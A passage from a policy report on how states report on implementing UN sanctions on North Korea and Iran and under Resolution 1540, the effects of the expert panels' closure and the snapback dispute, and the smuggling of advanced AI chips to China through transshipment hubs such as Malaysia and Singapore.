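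North Korea's nuclear tests are a more plausible cause. The country carried out two in 2016 and its largest in September 2017, two months after testing intercontinental missiles. But the three older resolutions also followed nuclear tests, and the one after the third test drew the weakest response. A single test evidently does not persuade many governments to report, but a rapid series may have kept ministers' attention on the subject.

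The sanctions also began to affect more trade. Resolution 2270 covered small arms, and Atwood and colleagues found that a growing number of states gave more detail on arms after it. Later resolutions covered seafood, textiles, fuel and foreign workers, which affected more companies and ministries. Wider scope was probably not the main cause of the rise in reporting, though, because the broad resolution 2397 drew fewer reports in its first year than resolution 2321 had in eight months. Wider sanctions also take longer to put into effect and to report on. The War on the Rocks commentary quotes one Southeast Asian official as saying, "We are a year's worth of UN resolutions behind."

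The timing only partly supports the explanation that US pressure raised reporting. Congress passed its law two weeks before resolution 2270, but the State Department did not submit its strategy until four months after reports on resolution 2321 were due, and the "maximum pressure" campaign came after reporting had begun to rise. American diplomats may have been pressing for reports before the strategy or the campaign, and the campaign could have strengthened the rise.

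Some governments probably reported for reasons of their own. Eritrea sent its first and only report in 2018, and the Council lifted its arms embargo on Eritrea in November that year. A government that wants UN sanctions against it lifted has good reason to appear cooperative about sanctions on other countries.

The most likely explanation is that the tests and US diplomacy drew more attention to the sanctions, leading governments that had stopped reporting to start again. It is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed, because the tests, the wider sanctions and the pressure all came within two years. Atwood and colleagues list the reasons for the rise as a question for further research. A useful test would be to compare the countries on the State Department's list with similar countries not on it.

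It is less clear that non-reporting states began to report any faster. The average stayed at about four new reporters a year. But those whose start dates are known, such as Iraq, Venezuela, Namibia and Eritrea, began between 2016 and 2018, so there may have been a short burst of new reporters followed by several years with very few.

### How resolution 1540 came close to full coverage

Resolution 1540 provides the best evidence that most non-reporting states can be brought to report. In October 2005, a year after the first deadline, 67 states had not reported, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*. By March 2026, only eight of the 193 UN members had still not reported, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

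Stronger wording does not explain the difference. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* show that the Council only "calls upon" states to report under Resolution 1540 too, and that the committee doesn't prescribe a template. But states had six months to write their first report under that resolution, compared with 30 days for their first report on North Korea.

The table compares the two regimes over the same length of time. The United Nations gave the figure for September 2006.

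| | Resolution 1540 | North Korea sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | October 2004 | November 2006 |
| States with no report, early count | 59 (September 2006) | 123 (April 2007) |
| States with no report, 15 and a half years later | 8 (March 2022) | 62 (October 2022) |
| Reduction | 86% | 50% |

The early count of missing reports on North Korea came only five months after the deadline, when many governments were probably just late. Their late reports should have made the later drop larger, so the comparison may understate how much better resolution 1540 did.

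Resolution 1540 was also well ahead of the North Korea sanctions in reporting from the beginning, and the 2006 seminars can't explain that early lead. In April 2006, 18 months after the reporting deadline, the 1540 Committee (2006) counted 62 states without a first report. The number of states without a first report on the North Korea sanctions took almost 16 years to fall that low.

One likely reason is that resolution 1540 does not name a target country, so a government can report without taking sides against anyone. But the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban do name their targets, and according to UN News only 48 states had not reported on those. Few governments minded offending Al-Qaida, and many feared an attack. Reporting may therefore depend more on whether governments see the target as a threat to themselves than on whether the resolution names one.

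Persistence better explains the later progress. The committee noticed that 55 of the 62 states that had not reported were in three regions, and it proposed to take this into account in its outreach. It also decided to help national authorities prepare their first reports, and its chairman met the regional groups in New York. The Council repeated its call for first reports in 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022, and asked the committee to make its expertise available to the states that had not submitted one. Seventeen states had still not reported in 2016. Mozambique's first report, in March 2022, reduced the number to eight.

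The committee has had a group of experts for most of this time. The committee's current mandate runs until November 2032, whereas the Council usually renewed the North Korea panel's mandate for about a year at a time. The North Korea panel also investigated violations, which the 1540 experts do not do, so a government with a contract that might have breached sanctions may have been reluctant to invite the panel in to help with a report.

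The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) lists 46 states and 20 organizations that offer help with carrying out Resolution 1540. The committee matches these offers with requests, but it received only five new requests in 2025. That year the committee and its experts visited four countries to work on national action plans, which set out what a government intends to do next. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a similar workshop in Costa Rica in April 2026. Germany paid for the workshop, and more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended. Such a meeting lets the foreign ministry get its answers in two days instead of writing to each office and waiting for replies.

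Despite this system, eight states have still not reported. The committee contacted them in June 2024 and again in September 2025, and held bilateral meetings, but no other state has reported since Mozambique. The group of experts had only six of its nine members in March 2026. According to Security Council Report, Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction, and the United States has complained that one Council member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings. UNODA acknowledges that funding is also getting tighter.

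Reporting under Resolution 1540 is easier in one respect, because it calls for one initial report and leaves most updates to the state, while the North Korea resolutions set eight separate deadlines. But the comparison here counts any state that has ever reported, so one report was enough under either regime.

### Whether a thin report is worth having

One fair objection is that pressing states for reports produces paperwork instead of enforcement. A ministry under pressure can copy an old text and submit it, which raises the committee's count of reports without leading to any cargo inspections. The War on the Rocks commentary found that North Korea's evasion was largely keeping pace with the new sanctions in 2017, when reporting was rising quickly. In a small ministry, the person writing the report may also be the only one available to warn the ports about a suspicious ship.

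Even a thin report is still useful because it usually names an office to contact. In August 2024, Guatemala sent the 1718 Committee a single document covering all the North Korea resolutions (Government of Guatemala, 2024). It identifies the foreign ministry as the body that informs the other national authorities about the sanctions, so an investigator with a question about a Guatemalan company would at least know where to send it.

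Stopping a shipment can depend on knowing which office to call. The Small Arms Survey describes a case in Rotterdam, where Dutch customs had a tip about a ship officially bound for China. The suspect container lay under an aircraft fuselage, so unloading it could damage the fuselage and delay the ship. Customs contacted the foreign ministry, and the trade minister decided to have the container unloaded. It held a large quantity of vodka, believed to be headed for North Korea. The customs officers knew which ministry to contact, but a foreign official with a similar tip might not.

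However, a committee can collect contacts without collecting reports. The 1540 Committee asks each state to name a point of contact, and 157 had done so by March 2026. Since 185 had filed reports, at least 28 states had reported without naming a contact. An old report may also list an office that has since closed or changed its duties. If the main benefit of a thin report is a contact, the 1718 Committee could get most of that benefit by asking each government once a year for a name, an office and a telephone number.

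## Reporting after the expert panels were shut down

A report with little detail, or a contact list, helps only if somebody follows it up. The Panel of Experts on North Korea did most of the follow-up there until its mandate ended on 30 April 2024. A panel on Iran had a mandate from September 2025 to September 2026, but no members were ever appointed. The reporting paragraphs have outlasted both panels, although Russia and China say those on Iran no longer apply.

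### What the North Korea panel did with reports

The panel worked for almost 15 years and published two reports a year, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). It could compare a national report with the resolutions, see which measures the government had left out, and write to ask about them. It could also compare the government's account with what it knew about ships and companies in that country. If many states had the same gap, it could tell the Council, as it did in 2017 about missing domestic laws.

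The European Union's mission passed on the panel's March 2021 recommendations in a note. Qatar's National Counter-Terrorism Committee then sent them to the customs authority, the transport ministry, the passport directorate and the financial regulators, according to the *Note verbale dated 13 December 2024* (2024) from Qatar's mission to the UN. The panel's last report dates from 7 March 2024, so governments have had no newer recommendations from it to pass on.

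The 1718 Committee doesn't comment on the quality of national reports, so a ministry that submits two sentences of stock phrases is now unlikely to receive any follow-up.

Writing a report still has some value when nobody checks it. To write one, the foreign ministry has to find out what the customs service and the bank supervisor are doing. Once the UN publishes the report, a journalist or another government can hold the state to what it said. But both benefits depend on detail, and a government has less reason to provide detail if it expects no questions.

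### Reports on North Korea since the panel ended

The 1718 Committee continued to receive and publish national reports. On 2 August 2024, three months after the panel's mandate ended, the committee's chair sent states a note encouraging them to submit any additional information they had on how they were carrying out the sanctions. Guatemala sent its report that month. Qatar sent one in December, and the UN published it three days later.

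Few other governments seem to have responded. Qatar's report was the eighth document in the committee's series for 2024, so the committee had probably published no more than eight reports that year by mid-December. A request for "additional" information makes more sense for a government like Guatemala's, which had already reported on every resolution, than for one that has never reported.

Qatar's report is fairly specific about its laws, citing a 2019 counter-terrorism act and two attorney general decisions as the basis for freezing assets. It also describes an electronic platform that notifies customs, aviation and shipping authorities and financial firms of changes to the sanctions list, and requires them to report back by set deadlines.

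The report is vaguer about enforcement. Qatar writes that it has shut down all North Korean companies in the country and removed all North Korean workers, but gives no names, numbers or dates. The panel could have asked which companies Qatar had closed and compared the answer with its own files, but nobody at the UN now has that job.

The committee is still working on national reporting, and in November 2025 it covered those efforts in an open briefing for all UN members, according to *United Nations Security Council 1718 Committee* (Daley Whitworth, 2025), a statement by an Australian diplomat. But much of the committee's routine work depends on its chair. Switzerland (2024), which held the post for two years, said its ambassador had circulated 466 notes and signed 242 letters, or about ten letters a month.

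As of August 2026, the committee had gone all year without a chair, according to Security Council Report. The Council's president had been giving the chair's briefings instead, but the presidency passes to a different country every month. A president could send reminders to non-reporting states but would leave the post before most of them replied.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024, 11 governments set up their own body, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, to report on violations of the North Korea sanctions. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a letter to the Council, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025) said it intended to help states carry out the resolutions in full and did not replace the panel.

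The team had published two reports by August 2026. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and the second, that October, covered North Korea's cyber operations and its IT workers abroad. The old panel would have published three or four reports in the same period.

The team's one clear advantage over the panel is that Russia can't veto its mandate. In its first report, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the team concluded that North Korea and Russia intended to deepen their military cooperation in breach of Council resolutions. National reports would not have revealed this, because Russia had reported on all eight North Korea resolutions by October 2022, before most of this cooperation began.

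The duty to cooperate with UN sanctions bodies doesn't extend to the team, so it can't demand reports from non-reporting states on the Council's behalf. Neither of the team's reports is about national implementation reports. The team could still review such reports if its members wished, since a joint statement published by the UK government describes its purpose as monitoring and reporting on the implementation of the UN measures.

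The team's membership may also limit its influence. All 11 members have reported on North Korea. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, and none is a Pacific island state. Those regions had 55 of the 62 non-reporting states in October 2022.

Security Council Report writes that some Council members appear to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. It suggests adding members and explaining more about how the team works. North Korea calls the team's activities illegal and irrelevant to the UN, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. Adding an African or Caribbean member would probably help most with non-reporting states, which could then less easily dismiss the team as a group of American allies.

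### The dispute over snapback

The permanent members of the Council disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It also contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. If a country in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

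France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. A draft resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September. Russia and China also proposed a six-month extension, until 18 April 2026. The Council rejected it by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations.

The United Nations dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September 2025, while Britain gives 28 September. Time zones probably explain the difference, since midnight in London is still the previous evening in New York.

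The UN Secretariat then notified member states that the old resolutions applied again, and restored the 1737 Committee's website and sanctions list. Iran's mission to the UN objected in its *Letter dated 28 September 2025* (2025) that only the Council could decide this. It pointed out that the Secretariat had taken no such step in 2020, when the United States claimed to have triggered snapback and the Council was divided.

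The two sides set out their arguments again at a Council meeting in March 2026. The table draws on a UN transcript of that meeting and on Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

| Point in dispute | Russia, supported by China | Britain, France and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Europeans' right to use snapback | They lost it by keeping their own sanctions and failing to deliver the deal's economic benefits. | France says it never broke its obligations, and that Iran rejected the system Europe offered to keep the deal working. |
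| Steps required first | The Europeans had to go through the deal's dispute procedure, which never properly began. | The Europeans say they used that procedure in 2020. |
| The vote of 19 September 2025 | It had no effect, because the notification was void. | The Council did not continue the relief, so the sanctions returned. |
| The expiry date of 18 October 2025 | Resolution 2231 expired, and the Council's work on the issue ended. | Only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions expired. |

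Almost everything depends on the first two points. If the notification was valid, the sanctions returned three weeks before the expiry date, so that date matters much less. If it was void, the UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently in October 2025.

Britain and France seem to have the stronger case. Under resolution 2231, the sanctions return automatically 30 days after a country sends the notification, and nobody is assigned to decide whether that country has kept the deal itself. Liberia, an elected Council member, read the resolution in much the same way in March and said that its vote reflected "no political alignment". The 2020 precedent is also weaker than Iran suggests, because the United States had left the deal two years earlier, whereas even Russia still described the three Europeans as participants.

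Russia's argument is still serious. It relies on the principle that a party that breaks an agreement can't use the agreement's procedures for its own benefit, and Russia says that advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice support this. Russia made the argument before it lost the vote. The *Explanatory note on the Security Council resolution 2231 (2015) mechanism* (2025), by Russia's mission to the UN, accompanied a letter of 11 August, more than two weeks before the notification. The Court could give an opinion on the dispute if the Council or the General Assembly asked for one.

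### The 1737 Committee without agreement

Most Council members treat the 1737 Committee as restored, but it decides by consensus, so Russia and China, which both have seats on it, can each block a decision. According to Security Council Report, the committee held no meetings between 27 September 2025 and 8 June 2026. During that time the United States proposed an update to the sanctions list, and a senior UN official proposed eight people for the panel. The committee approved neither proposal, apparently because Russia and China objected.

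The two countries also blocked the committee's draft reports to the Council in March and June. The United States argued that their formal objection to the March report showed that the committee existed. In a joint statement that month, the two countries said the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish the 1737 Committee or its Panel of Experts", according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

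The dispute also left the North Korea committee without a chair. The Council usually agrees on the chairs of its committees as a package, and disagreement over the 1737 Committee held up the whole package for 2026. Russia accused the European countries and their allies of holding the other posts hostage, while Denmark and Latvia blamed the members that refused to accept snapback. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the Council still had no agreement in mid-August.

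The Secretariat told governments that the resolutions on Iran applied again, but neither it nor the committee seems to have asked them for new implementation reports. No state seems to have filed one. Security Council Report's account of the June draft, which covered the committee's first nine months, mentions no national reports. The committee used to count these in its annual reports, so the June draft would probably have mentioned any that had arrived.

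Some governments act as though the sanctions are in force. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze in those nine months and objected to none of them, although Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognize the committee. France said that the requests and notifications came from states in various regions. The requests are weak evidence that the same governments would report if the committee asked, because a government that asks for an exemption usually wants to release money or make a payment, and it gets nothing comparable for filing a report.

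### The veto of September 2026

Most Council members held that snapback also revived the Iran panel's mandate for one year. The panel never started work because the committee must agree on its members by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026 (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The United States proposed extending it for another year.

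Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) quotes the US deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, as saying the vetoes were meant "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the proposal had no legal basis because snapback was illegal.

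VOA's *It's Time to Hold Iran Accountable at the UN*, a US government editorial, alleges that Russia has repeatedly acquired ballistic missiles from Iran and gave Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. A panel would probably have investigated such deals, so if the allegations are true, Russia had a practical reason for the veto as well as a legal one.

States were still required to report after the veto. A panel's mandate has an end date, so a permanent member can close the panel by vetoing one renewal. The sanctions and the committee have no end date, and removing them would take a new resolution, which a permanent member that supports them could veto. When the permanent members disagree, a sanctions regime can therefore easily lose its investigators but keep its reporting requirements, as has now happened with both North Korea and Iran.

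Two weeks later Britain told the General Assembly that the veto would make the 1737 Committee's work harder, but that the sanctions remained "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). France said after the veto that it would study how to keep enforcing the sanctions. One possibility was a monitoring team like the one for North Korea, with France, Germany, Britain and the United States as members.

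Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported that on 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Massoud describes it as a UN body, but Russia and China could veto any body that needed the Security Council's approval. So it would probably have to operate outside the UN on its members' own authority, like the team that monitors the North Korea sanctions. It does not appear to have started work by early December 2026.

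Such a body would have a harder task than its counterpart for North Korea. A government that received questions about Iran could refuse to answer on the grounds that the sanctions had expired. Russia and China want the Council to ease the sanctions on North Korea, but they don't claim that those have expired.

The United States has meanwhile worked directly with some governments. Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* describes a symposium at which several countries agreed to receive tailored American technical assistance. This assistance may improve enforcement more than a round of national reports, but other states would have no public record of what these governments changed.

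### The position of a small state

Eighty-nine states had never reported on Iran by the end of 2013, and the number has probably not changed since. Most of them have few officials to spare for a legal dispute between permanent members of the Security Council. Britain tells them the UN Charter obliges them to apply the sanctions, while Russia and China deny that any such sanctions exist. The Secretariat's notice of September 2025 supports Britain's position, but Russia and Iran say the Secretariat had no right to issue it.

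For most of these governments, carrying out the sanctions is safer. If Russia is right, a state that complied has given up some lawful trade with Iran, probably very little for a Caribbean or Pacific island. If Britain is right, a state that ignored the sanctions has broken the Charter, and its banks may also face American penalties. The choice is harder for a country that trades heavily with Iran or depends on Chinese loans.

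The law and the practical incentives conflict on whether a state should file a report. If the sanctions are back in force, so is the binding requirement to report under resolution 1737. But the deadline for those reports passed in February 2007 and snapback does not seem to have set a new one, so a state that has never reported is either almost 20 years late or not required to report.

States that did report can say they met the requirement years ago, but their reports describe laws from 2007 to 2013. Some states presumably repealed those laws after the Council ended the sanctions in January 2016, so the old reports could mislead anyone who relies on them today.

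A government that decided to report would also have trouble finding someone to receive its report. It would normally write to the committee's chair. In March 2026 the United States acted as chair because it held the Council presidency, but Russia or China would presumably refuse to act as chair when its turn came. The report would appear on a committee website that Russia considers illegal. A small state that reported could therefore antagonize two permanent members and get no reply.

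Smaller states on the Council have dealt with the dispute differently. Liberia and Panama have openly supported the restored committee. The Democratic Republic of the Congo called for dialogue and respect for international obligations in March, without saying whether snapback was valid. Somalia voted against extending the sanctions relief in September 2025, but abstained on whether to hold the March 2026 meeting and on the panel's renewal that September. States outside the Council do not have to vote, so they can more easily avoid taking a position.

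A state that wants to put its laws on record without taking sides could update its report under Resolution 1540. The Council has encouraged such updates, according to the United Nations, and no permanent member disputes that the resolution is in force. An update would cover controls on nuclear and missile goods, which are central to the Iran sanctions. It would leave out the arms embargo and the freezing of listed people's assets, so it could not fully replace a report to the 1737 Committee.

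## Transshipment states and the diversion of AI chips

Gaps in reporting do the most harm in transshipment countries, which controlled goods pass through on the way to their final destination. Goods suspected of being for Iran's banned programs often passed through such countries. Smugglers have also moved many advanced AI chips to China through Southeast Asia since the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022.

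These restrictions are American, so no UN committee collects national reports on them. Whether such a report would have revealed a particular smuggling route is therefore hypothetical, but some cases are detailed enough to suggest an answer.

### One crate of servers

Suppose a crate of servers with AI chips leaves Taiwan by sea, and the real buyer is in Shanghai. If the ship calls at Singapore and the crate stays on board, it is in transit. Singapore's customs officers may know of it only from a line on the ship's cargo list.

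Transshipment occurs when, for example, dockworkers at Port Klang in Malaysia unload a crate from one ship and load it onto another. The crate may sit in the yard for several days, but nobody in Malaysia buys it, and the only local company involved may be a freight forwarder.

If a Malaysian company instead imports the crate, clears it through customs and later sends it to Shanghai, that is a re-export. Officials then have more information, because there is an importer with an address and they can compare its imports with its exports.

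A free zone is a fenced area, often at a port or airport, where companies can land, store and repack goods without paying duty or formally importing them. A crate could change ships there, or spend a month in a warehouse and leave with a new label. Customs paperwork is usually lighter inside the zone, though the country's criminal law still applies.

A law that covers only exports may not apply to a shipment passing through Singapore or Port Klang. Resolution 1540 has required states since 2004 to control transit, transshipment and re-export as well as exports, but each country defines these terms for itself, so the same shipment may need a permit in one port and not in another.

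### Large ports and reporting

Countries with the busiest ports tend to submit their national reports on sanctions against North Korea. Atwood and colleagues identified the 42 UN members that had the 98 largest ports in 2020 and compared their reporting with the average for their region.

| Region | Average resolutions covered, states with a very large port | Average resolutions covered, whole region |
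|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Americas | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Asia | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Europe | 7.9 | 6.7 |

The regional averages include the port states, so the gap between those states and their neighbors is somewhat larger than the table shows. The gap probably exists partly because a country needs a capable administration to run a very large port, and that administration can also write reports.

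Nine countries handled about two-thirds of the world's maritime trade in 2020. Eight of them had reported on all eight North Korea resolutions, and the ninth, the United Arab Emirates, had reported on five. Singapore has the world's second-busiest container port, so it is almost certainly one of the eight countries that had reported on every resolution. Bangladesh is an exception among the port states because it had submitted no reports, but its port is much smaller than Singapore's or Dubai's.

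A committee that focused on non-reporting states would therefore miss most of the major hubs. Malaysia, which appears in nearly every chip case below, has filed all its reports on North Korea. If a UN regime on AI chips followed the same pattern, the hubs would file their reports and the committee would have to judge whether they were true.

### How three hubs got their trade laws

Singapore acted first with its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which took effect in January 2003 and covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering. Goods that pass through without leaving a free trade zone generally need a permit only if they are among the more sensitive items.

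Malaysia and the UAE acted after the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy on its way to Libya, and inspectors there found centrifuge parts on board. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and the network had sent them through Dubai.

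Resolution 1540 followed six months later, but both countries took years to legislate. The UAE passed its first export-control law in August 2007, after the US Commerce Department had proposed stricter rules for countries it considered a diversion risk. In 2021 the UAE replaced that law with a broader one, which covers transit and transshipment and applies in the free zones. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before its prime minister went to Washington for a summit on nuclear security. The act requires a permit to export, transship or carry in transit any item on the control list, and has a catch-all clause for unlisted items.

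Enforcement varied much more than the laws did. In 2017, seven years after Malaysia passed its act, the North Korea panel described how a front company called Glocom had sold North Korean military radios from Malaysia. Companies in Dubai kept appearing in American prosecutions over goods for Iran long after 2007.

Singapore prosecuted Chinpo Shipping, which had paid for the *Chong Chon Gang* to pass through the Panama Canal. But in 2017 the High Court overturned the conviction under the North Korea regulations, because prosecutors had not shown that the arms on board could contribute to a nuclear program. Singapore's rules were narrower than they looked, which became clear only in court. A national report that simply named the regulations would not have revealed this.

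Limits on AI chips had another gap because the United States set them alone, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Countries that base their control lists on that arrangement therefore did not automatically cover the chips. In March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025).

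The permit rule that Malaysia introduced that July applies to high-performance AI chips of US origin. It extends controls beyond exports to chips that only change ships in Malaysia, but it may not cover chips designed outside the United States. That would matter for a UN regime, which would presumably cover AI chips from any country.

The UAE relies more on the conditions that Washington attaches to US licenses. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 submits its reports to the American government, so other countries cannot easily check them.

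### Diversion cases in 2025 and 2026

The largest prosecution so far concerns three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. A US indictment charges them with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The indictment does not name the company. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes an alleged route through Taiwan and intermediaries in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, with false documents and dummy equipment allegedly used to get past audits.

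A Malaysian report from 2024 could have revealed one weakness in this case, which was that Malaysia did not yet require a permit for AI chips. The dummy equipment could not have come to light this way, because an official who believed the audits would have reported in good faith that the servers were where they should be.

Singapore's main case concerns servers that local firms sent to Malaysia. Four companies, three of them from the Aperia Group, face charges of false representation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Four individuals also face new charges, according to Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026). In November 2026 prosecutors charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

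These charges of fraud and money laundering let Singapore prosecute people for lying without enforcing American export rules. A national report would normally describe the Strategic Goods (Control) Act and leave out fraud law, which is what prosecutors ended up using. If the chips were not on Singapore's control list, as seems likely, a report that went through the list item by item would have shown that.

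Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is under criminal investigation by the US Department of Justice. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The suspicion rests largely on a mismatch in chip counts. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI.

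A missing chip may have been smuggled, but it could also be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Although an ordinary implementation report would not have revealed the shortfall, one that counted the chips entering Malaysia, leaving it and held in its data centers might have. But Malaysia probably could not have supplied those figures. In November 2026 its trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry added that it had never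 cleared either company.

The United States put SpeedMatrix on a trade blacklist, and the data-center operator DayOne then cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

Malaysia has also intercepted some shipments. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 72 servers that the shippers had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million and also falsely described, in the airport's free trade zone. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

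The permit rule gave officers a reason to hold both shipments, and a national report could have described the rule accurately. An incident report would have been more useful to other hubs, which could then look for the same shippers and false labels. The airport's customs director declined to name the country the chips came from or their final destination because the investigation was still open. Other governments may have received those details privately.

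The most awkward case for any paperwork-based system emerged at the end of November 2026. Financing documents filed in China listed a rack of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan and placed a second Blackwell server at the same site in Shanghai. A separate record named Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Gigabyte said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export license, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) and TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

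If Gigabyte is right, the exporter followed the rules and the license was genuine. The exporting country would have cited the sale in its national report as an example of the system working. The failure came after delivery, and someone would have had to visit the buyer to discover it.

Smaller shipments may be easier to trace. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so the shippers had not disguised them, which suggests that they did not expect customs to object. A report from each country on whether chips in transit needed a permit could have revealed that gap. This is the clearest case here where such a report would have helped.

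Documented cases in the Gulf are much harder to find. None of the 12 alleged smugglers or networks that Epoch AI lists is obviously based there, and the three transit countries in the C4ADS study are all in South or Southeast Asia. The United States has closely supervised most of the Gulf's large purchases, which may have discouraged diversion. Investigators may also have searched less thoroughly there. Dubai's history as a route to Iran is a reason for caution, but not evidence that chips have taken the same route.

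### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit because newer chips can do the work of several H100s. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

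The researchers estimated the amount of diversion in two ways. First, they added up the allegations in indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of all diversion. This gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. The second method used reporting from inside China, where journalists have counted sellers of banned chips and asked how much they sell. It gave a middle estimate of about 700,000.

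The detection rate matters most, but it is unknown. Epoch AI considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations, or 89 percent, and no court has yet ruled on either. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a warehouse, the estimate based on diversion would fall considerably.

Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 136,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. However, the ChinaTalk estimate started from the Center's, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the Center, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

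Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese buyers have little reason to hide such imports, because selling these chips is legal in China. Some of the $3.2 billion difference may be innocent. Two countries' figures often differ for trade that goes through Hong Kong, since the exporter may record the first stop while the importer records the country of origin. But the difference is large, and anyone could have noticed it without a report from Malaysia.

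AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so the 102 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur would contain roughly 800. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. The two figures cover different years, and not all of the smuggled chips went through Malaysia, but customs officers are probably stopping only a small fraction of the trade.

### Why the weakest hub matters most

Suppose, using invented numbers, that smugglers send 900 chips to a banned buyer and can choose among three hubs. Customs officers intercept 60 percent of the diverted chips at hubs A and B, but 5 percent at hub C.

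| | Caught at A (60%) | Caught at B (60%) | Caught at C (5%) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers send 300 chips through each hub | 180 | 180 | 15 | 375 |
| Smugglers send all 900 through hub C | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

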